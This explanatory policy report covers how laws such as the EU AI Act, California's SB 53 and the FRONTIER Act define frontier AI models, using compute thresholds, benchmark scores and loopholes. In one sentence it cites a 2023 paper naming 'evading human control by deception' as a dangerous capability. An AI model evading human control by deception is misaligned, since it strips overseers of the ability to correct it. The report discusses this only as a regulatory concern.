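# Defining Frontier AI Models and the Duties of Frontier Labs

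## What a frontier model is and why rules need a line

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that apply to these models but not to most other AI. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, describes laws passed by the European Union, California and New York. The duties include publishing technical documentation, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

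Each of these laws has to define where the frontier begins. A startup needs to know whether the law covers the model it plans to train, and a regulator needs to know whom to inspect. A threshold set too low imposes paperwork on universities and small firms whose models add little to the danger, while one set too high leaves a dangerous model uncovered. California's legislature considered this trade-off when it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

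### How a general-purpose model is built

Many AI systems do one job, such as recommending videos or generating music. A general-purpose model, which researchers also call a foundation model, can do many jobs that its maker never specified. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

To train a model, a developer usually starts by gathering an enormous body of text and computer code and splitting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A finished model consists of little besides its weights, so labs guard the weights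 file because anyone who copies it has the model.

After this first stage, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. For computer code, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests. Developers repeat and mix these later stages, and an outside company that obtains the weights can continue the training.

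Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. Sexton compares this to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The totals for frontier models have 25 or more zeros, so people write them as powers of ten.

Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model. To measure what the model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, and the score is the share that the model solves. Some benchmarks test general ability, while others test skill in a single hazardous field.

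### What "frontier" means

In ordinary use, "frontier" means the state of the art. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026: ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, listed eight for March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1. The two lists have six companies in common but no models.

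Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped off the frontier because other models overtook it, which could have happened without any change to its weights. "Frontier" describes a model's position relative to its rivals, so a fixed description of the model cannot capture that position for long.

A definition can be relative in this way, but it then has to specify how far a model may trail the leader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, let general-purpose models and systems trail the best by up to a year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no number. It adds that the boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. On that view, a model could cross the line without further training when someone connects it to a company's servers.

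The regulatory definition of the term was first based more on danger than on how a model ranked against others. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the proposed precautions, such as risk assessment before release, have to start before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

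Their definition also leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones. The paper cites researchers who had a drug-discovery program search for the most toxic molecules it could find and got over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws would suit such tools better because their makers can foresee the harm, which makers of general-purpose models often cannot do.

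The authors did not fully agree on a definition. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes at the limits of what AI can do, for instance by using more compute than any model already in use, because a regulator could apply that test without first judging how dangerous a model might be. They all conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a statute.

Also in July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government that drew the line purely in relation to existing models. Where the commitments mention particular models, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. Those provisions therefore covered no publicly available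 model when they were announced. They would also exclude a later model that only matched GPT-4, as well as narrower systems, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out at the time.

The word "current" causes more trouble because the text does not specify whether it means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, almost every serious new model comes into scope within a few years, as GPT-4's level of ability becomes ordinary. Under the other reading, only a model that sets a new record counts, and one with nearly the same abilities is exempt.

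### Four ways to turn the notion into a rule

Most regulators use a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US law sets thresholds of $250 billion in assets for banks and 100 parts per million of lead for children's products. A threshold is always somewhat unfair to cases near it, because risk rises gradually but scrutiny increases all at once. Which quantity to use for AI is still an open question.

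Training compute is the commonest choice. Models that took more compute to train tend to be more capable across more tasks, and a developer knows its compute budget in advance. A rule can instead look at general benchmark scores, either by setting a fixed score or by asking how close a model comes to the leader; this lies nearest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". It can also go straight to dangerous capabilities and test whether a model can, say, find and exploit flaws in software. Support for rules based on capability has grown, and some of it comes from industry: OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does". Finally, a rule can look past the model to the company, and spare those with few employees or little revenue. (Legislators sometimes count a model's users as well, though so far mostly as a supplement.)

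These four tests can give four different answers about the same model. Larkfield, an invented firm, has sixty employees and $40 million in annual revenue. It trained its model, Heron, on a modest budget and spent an unusually large share of it on reinforcement learning in software security. Heron is middling at writing and mathematics but excellent at hacking.

| Test | Heron and Larkfield | Covered? |
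|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes at the EU's figure of 10^25; no at California's 10^26 |
| General benchmarks, within a year of the leader | Eighteen months behind | No |
| Dangerous capability in cyberattack | Level with the best models | Yes |
| Company revenue above several hundred million dollars | $40 million | No |

Suppose that a large software company buys Larkfield. The purchase changes the result of the revenue test, though Heron is no more dangerous than before. Or suppose that Larkfield had bought twice the compute and wasted half of it on a failed training method. Depending on how a law counts the failed work, Heron might move closer to the compute line without becoming more capable.

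The right answer depends on what the rule is for, and Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle that the threshold should match the aim. If the aim is to stop cyberattacks, the capability test is right about Heron and the revenue test is badly wrong. But if legislators mainly want to keep compliance costs from bankrupting a sixty-person firm, the revenue test is working as intended. Real laws usually have both aims, so they combine tests. SB 53 uses compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer (the statutory term for whoever trains a frontier model), and then revenue to decide which of those developers have the heavier duties. A firm like Larkfield meets neither test. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

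### Five standards for judging a definition

A good definition should track risk, be simple, and be hard to evade. Developers should be able to apply it before training begins, and outsiders should be able to check the result. SB 53 names several of these standards. It requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that let developers find out early whether the law covers them, and that parties other than the developer can verify. These instructions closely follow three criteria in the California report, which appeared three months before the law.

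The main standard for a definition is that it track risk, and the other standards serve that purpose. Drawing on legal scholarship, Anderljung and colleagues say a definition should exclude cases that need no regulation and include cases that do. Heron shows how a threshold can fail to meet the second requirement. A compute rule fails to meet the first when it covers a very large model that no test has found to be dangerous. Some of this excess coverage results from caution, and Anderljung and colleagues expected any workable definition to cover too much.

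Labs need to know early whether a rule covers them, because some duties are worthless if they arrive late. A lab cannot secure its weights retroactively, and it will struggle to document its choice of training data properly if it learns of the requirement only after release. Labs can tell in advance whether they will cross a compute threshold, since they plan compute closely for budget reasons. Capability is much harder to predict. Developers can forecast quite accurately how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but this gives little indication of when a specific skill will appear. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments that some skills emerge abruptly, so that small trial runs may not reveal what a larger model will do. Researchers dispute how abrupt these jumps are, and part of the effect may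 come from all-or-nothing scoring. Nobody yet has a dependable method for certifying before training whether a planned model will be dangerous.

The case for outside verification rests partly on experience with an earlier AI rule in New York. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the rule let each company decide whether it was covered, and they cite research that found widespread "null compliance", meaning that companies could decide they were out of scope without consequence. Outsiders can rerun a capability test if they have access to the model. They need the cooperation of whoever operates or monitors the data centre to check a compute figure, and they may be unable to check the size of a training data set.

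Simplicity matters most to those the rule is meant to exempt. A university group should be able to tell from one number that the law does not apply to it. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions, fixed in advance, and suggested a blanket exemption for models below a stated amount of compute.

California's list omits resistance to evasion, though parts of SB 53 make evasion harder. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, so a developer can't escape by stopping the first training run just under the line and doing the rest as "fine-tuning". It also adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, presumably to stop a rich company from housing its model in a small subsidiary. Other gaps are harder to close. For example, one developer can publish the weights of a model below the line, and someone else can then train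 it past the line. Anderljung and colleagues considered placing minimal conditions on publishing the weights of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. That would narrow the gap, but it would also regulate many of the small and academic developers the threshold was meant to exempt.

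## Thresholds based on training compute

A compute threshold uses a single number, the amount of compute used in training, to determine whether a model is at the frontier. Outsiders can often estimate this number if the developer publishes how many parameters (weights) the model has and how many tokens it was trained on.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The usual rule of thumb for such a model is:

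training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in American rules.

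Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into parallel blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. A token requires no arithmetic from the parameters it skips, so the formula should include only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using the total parameter count would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly placing the model far above the threshold.

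One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running for 100 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. This method suits a developer, who knows which chips it used and for how long, or a cloud company with billing records.

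Both methods are approximate. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic and any part of the run that the developer repeated. These errors hardly matter for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, since each is more than a factor of two from the nearest threshold, but they could affect whether a model closer to a threshold is counted as crossing it. Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model has to generate every attempt before anyone can score it. Models also generate text in ordinary use, so a lawyer could dispute whether those operations count as training.

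### Where the lines fall and what they count

| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning and other later training | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Counted, if before deployment | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Not specified | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Counted | In force |
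| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Counted | Bill in the US House |

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it links to "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. It can seek to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

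"Cumulative" covers more than the first training run. According to an explanatory recital, it includes work meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed, and the recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning fits that description, though the recital does not list it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the wording leaves unclear whether any amount of fine-tuning counts, however small, or only amounts above some level.

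Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions. It did not address fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

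Under SB 53, a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26-operation threshold when training the model. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model that has no frontier developer.

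The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, copies California's definition almost word for word. The July draft prints the threshold as "10✖26", clearly a misprint for 10^26 operations. The bill counts other "substantial" modifications instead of California's other "material" ones, and it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That definition doesn't suit a clause about counting operations, because releasing weights uses no training compute. The bill would also let an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), no revised text had appeared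 a week later.

Thresholds can also be based on the cost of compute. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earn more than a set amount. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

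### Testing the case for compute

The argument for compute thresholds rests on four premises of unequal strength: compute tracks capability, developers know before training how much they will use, frontier amounts are expensive, and compute can be measured.

The tendency for models trained with more compute to be more capable is well established. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, calls compute "a useful proxy" because it correlates with benchmark performance. The tendency reflects scaling laws, the curves developers use to forecast a model's prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from the results of the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper that 14.4% more compute lowers the error by about 2%. By the same formula, a tenfold increase, the gap between the European and American thresholds, lowers it by about 29%.

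Such curves describe what happens when developers scale up one training method, and are a much poorer guide to models made in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The EU's presumption covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. So a compute threshold is good at separating frontier models from small ones, but it can put two models of similar ability on opposite sides.

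Developers can reliably predict how much compute a single planned run will use, and both the AI Act's notice rule and SB 53's coverage of people who intend to use the compute depend on that knowledge. They can predict a cumulative total less reliably. A company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, release it, and then run several rounds of reinforcement learning that add another 1.5 × 10^25. It would know the size of each run beforehand, but it may not know at the start that the total will pass 10^26.

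Most researchers can't afford a training run large enough to fall under these rules. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates from 2024 that put the cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million. At that price, a 10^25 run costs about $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford but nearly every university group could not. The European threshold is therefore much easier for small companies to reach than the American one, and both become easier to reach as prices fall. High costs also mean that regulators have few companies to monitor. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24.

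### Who checks the figure

Of the premises behind compute thresholds, measurability has the widest gap between principle and practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, because training needs large buildings full of power-hungry chips, and as quantifiable, because operations can be counted. But it finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of them has set up an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is right or that a company has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

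The public can calculate the training compute of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 only because Meta and DeepSeek published the number of parameters and training tokens. OpenAI, for example, has published neither for its recent models, so outside estimates of their compute depend on guesses about both.

Some ways to check training compute already exist. Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long for billing, and those records are enough for a rough hardware-based estimate. They do not cover a lab that owns its data centres, and a customer can split a training run between providers. Software can also recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

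Electricity meters are another rough check, because a large training run draws high power steadily for weeks. But so does a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

The most direct solution would be a counter in the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track floating-point operations. These are meant for debugging, though, and an operator with access to the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

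Executive Order 14110 tried the more modest approach of having cloud companies report very large clusters. To count, a cluster needed fast networking and a speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Ansari takes the order as evidence that a government can administer such reporting, but notes that its accuracy was never tested against anyone trying to cheat.

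What counts as training compute matters most for companies near the threshold. A company that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations could defend a figure of 0.9 × 10^26 by leaving out a failed run or the compute used to generate training data. A lab whose models are many times over the threshold could not credibly claim to be below it.

### Reaching the frontier with less training compute

A developer may also honestly stay below a threshold and still produce a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that make this possible: extended fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model, and using more compute when the model answers a request.

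Developers can use fine-tuning to avoid a compute threshold only if the law leaves it out of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning is too small to exploit this loophole, typically using under 1% of the original compute, and it is very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, roughly the smallest increase that should produce a detectable gain in general ability. California's SB 53, passed seven months after their paper, sets no such minimum.

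Reuse is harder to deal with. In distillation, the best-known form, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They also describe a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. SB 53 would cover this company even if it never released the teacher, because the law defines frontier developers by what they train. But the law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and the student is not one.

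The factor of ten is uncertain. It comes partly from students that are seven to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model does not always take proportionally less compute to train. In the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. Distillation also requires a good teacher, and someone usually has to train a frontier model before a developer can reach the frontier this way, so the method is more useful for catching up than for leading.

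In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model starts with part of its learning already done. Reported savings in training compute range from 20% to 76%. Cumulative counting under the AI Act would add the compute for both stages but would not correct for the saving. The largest reported saving cuts compute about fourfold, which would be enough to bring a model that would otherwise have taken 3 × 10^26 operations below the American threshold.

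The remaining technique needs no extra training. A developer can have a model reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that point, general ability levels off, but mathematics and programming keep improving for longer.

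Every threshold in the table above excludes the compute used to run a model after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers this the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and legislators have addressed least. Pistillo and Villalobos are less concerned, because the cost recurs with every request and a company serving millions of people can't easily afford a thousandfold increase in its bill. That is a good point about commercial products, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because someone looking for one serious flaw in a piece of software might need only a few expensive requests.

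### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute can fall while capability rises, as two OpenAI models appear to show. Epoch's researchers estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. They attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI has not published a training compute figure for either model.

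This is a different problem from the loopholes, because total training compute could fall from one flagship model to the next even when reinforcement learning is counted, as it is under SB 53. A ranking by compute would then place the weaker model above the stronger one. This wouldn't matter if both models were above a law's threshold, but a threshold between them would cover the weaker model and exempt the stronger one.

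This pair does not show that large training runs have stopped mattering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 reinforced doubts about scaling up pre-training, but argues that the race to do so is not over. If labs return to larger runs and keep the newer methods, compute and capability would rise together again, though their earlier relationship would no longer hold.

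### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. They reply that the threshold is meant to identify, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look, not to measure risk. Ansari calls compute a useful "pre-screen" that cannot regulate what happens after training, and Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools". But critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, argue that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to rely on.

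The reply is persuasive about harmless models that happen to be large, because covering one does little damage if the only consequence is an examination that it passes. How well the reply defends an actual law depends on what happens after a model crosses the threshold. The AI Act comes fairly close to using the threshold as a first filter, since a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the line. Under SB 53, crossing the threshold is enough to bring duties, though lighter ones for companies with less revenue, and the statute has no procedure for escaping them by showing that a particular model is safe.

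The reply does not help with dangerous models that used little compute, because if the filter misses them, nobody has a reason to look further. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom treated counting a model's cost and computations as an alternative to evaluating "the system's actual risks". A law can do both, but then it needs a second way to bring a model like DeepSeek-V3 to a regulator's attention.

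### How many models are above each line

At the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data and none known to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* later listed over 30 models above 10^25, the first being GPT-4 in 2023.

The count of zero for 10^26 operations is almost certainly out of date. Ansari's hardware paper estimates that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, which would mean sixteenfold growth in the two years to December 2026. A lab that trained a model with 10^25 operations in late 2024 and kept up with that trend would now be using 1.6 × 10^26. This suggests that several labs have crossed the American threshold. But labs can depart from the trend, as GPT-5 shows, so this calculation cannot replace a count.

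The number of models above the threshold will probably keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold.

All of these totals are uncertain because companies disclose so little. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for scores that matched or beat the weakest results of models known to be above 10^25, such as the original GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it would also pick up efficient models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, and miss large models that were never released. Public knowledge of which models exceed a compute threshold therefore depends partly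 on benchmark scores.

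## Thresholds based on general benchmark scores

A benchmark threshold classifies a model by its performance on general tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a model that reaches the frontier with little compute still gets a high score.

A benchmark threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 80% on a particular set of programming tasks, and a model that meets it will still meet it later. A relative threshold is a maximum distance from the best model's score, so a model that meets it can fall below it when better models are released.

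If a certain level of ability is dangerous, it stays dangerous after better models appear, and only an absolute threshold keeps covering every model that has it. A relative threshold makes more sense for examining the newest models. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the frontier because, all else being equal, people understand the most capable systems least well, since they are new.

### Fixed scores for companies below the frontier

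METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. The policy uses absolute thresholds. The developer chooses a score on each of several benchmarks, and a model counts as "pre-frontier" only if it scores below all of them. METR leaves the thresholds blank but suggests setting them conservatively below the state of the art of early 2024, and lists well-known models' scores as a guide.

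| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference scores in the template |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Grok 2 76.1%, GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | GPT-4o 91.0% |

The model must also score low on some easy-to-run tests of hazardous skills, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the team in charge notifies the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation, and a more demanding set of evaluations and safeguards takes effect. Until then, the developer publishes the model's scores with each release and forecasts how much more training compute would push it past the threshold.

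This rule is easy for a small lab to follow, since the lab can run the benchmarks itself and knows the threshold scores in advance. However, the thresholds become outdated quickly. Microsoft's Phi-4 (December 2024) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) are small models, yet both score slightly higher on the general index described below than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024. A threshold set near the top of the field in early 2024 would have started covering small research models within about a year. METR's template solves this problem by letting the developer change the scores after an internal review, but this lets the company move its own threshold.

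California considered a similar test in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of the bill. The early version covered models above a compute threshold, as well as models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature later replaced this definition with tests of compute and cost.

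### Distance from the leader

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit established in 2023 and funded by AI companies' membership fees. Its *Our mission* defines a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

The Forum uses this definition to decide which companies may join. It made the definition "intentionally more expansive" than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work. A broad definition does little harm as a membership rule, but in a law it would place duties on every company it covered.

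*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has a very similar rule, which covers models and systems that trail the best by no more than a year across a wide range of general tests. They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition. A developer could therefore meet their definition by giving an existing model better tools. Under the Forum's rule, but not theirs, a model that is mediocre in general could qualify through a high-risk assessment.

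A year is a long time in this field, but a much shorter gap would be hard to administer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the same index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. If a law covered only the leader, its duties would keep passing to a new company before the previous one had finished carrying them out.

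### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Neither definition specifies how to combine the benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, to place models on a single scale, including models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. A hard paper and an easy one can be put on a common scale if enough students took both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it estimates all of them together from the scores:

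expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

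Scores on the scale are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The calculation does not use training compute, release date or the developer's name.

### The 12-month rule on the index

The following example is only an illustration, because the Forum does not use this index to apply its rule. The example uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 and treats each model's release date as the start of wide deployment.

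On 1 September 2025, the best model that had been out for at least 12 months was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher, at 147.1, so it counted as a frontier model. A year later, the threshold was GPT-5's score of 150.0, and o3 no longer qualified.

| Date | Model to beat | Index score | o3 (147.1) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | Frontier | Not yet released |
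| 1 September 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Not frontier | Frontier |
| 31 December 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Not frontier | Not frontier |

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded its score five months earlier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also qualified in September 2026, though it was about seven months behind. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. A 12-month rule therefore places the best open-weight models well within the frontier, and their developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

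On 1 September 2026, 40 models from ten developers had higher scores than GPT-5 in Epoch's data. The count includes several versions of some models, such as the three sizes of GPT-5.6. It also includes a model from Thinking Machines, a much younger company than OpenAI or Google. This definition is broader than one that limits the frontier to three or four American labs.

The rule classifies Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 better than the EU's compute threshold, which separates them despite their similar abilities. When each came out, the model to beat was the original GPT-4, at 126.2. Llama scores 129.0 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, so both were frontier models on release. Epoch AI estimates that the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. But when DeepSeek released it in April 2026, the model to beat was o3, and V4-Pro's score of 149.2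 was higher than o3's. V4-Pro lost its frontier status in August, when GPT-5 had been out for a year.

### Problems with a moving line

The number of models covered depends heavily on the speed of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems within a time-based threshold. Something similar happened when GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. In March 2024, a year after its release, the only model that outscored it in Epoch's data was Claude 3 Opus, by 0.3 points. The rule that covered 40 models in September 2026 would have covered one or two then, leaving out Mistral Large and every Google model in the data.

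The answer in March 2024 was one or two, depending on how the word "other" is read. A model has to outperform all *other* models that are at least a year old, so the best of the old models still qualifies. On a literal reading, GPT-5 was a frontier model on 1 September 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released more than three months after GPT-5, was not, because its score is 149.97.

Nobody can measure capability to three hundredths of a point. Epoch gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 90% interval from 148.0 to 152.7, and more than a dozen other models have intervals that include 150. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day in July 2026. Inkling-Small scores 150.2 and Inkling scores 148.7, so the rule covers only Inkling-Small, though their intervals overlap so much that Inkling could easily be the more capable model.

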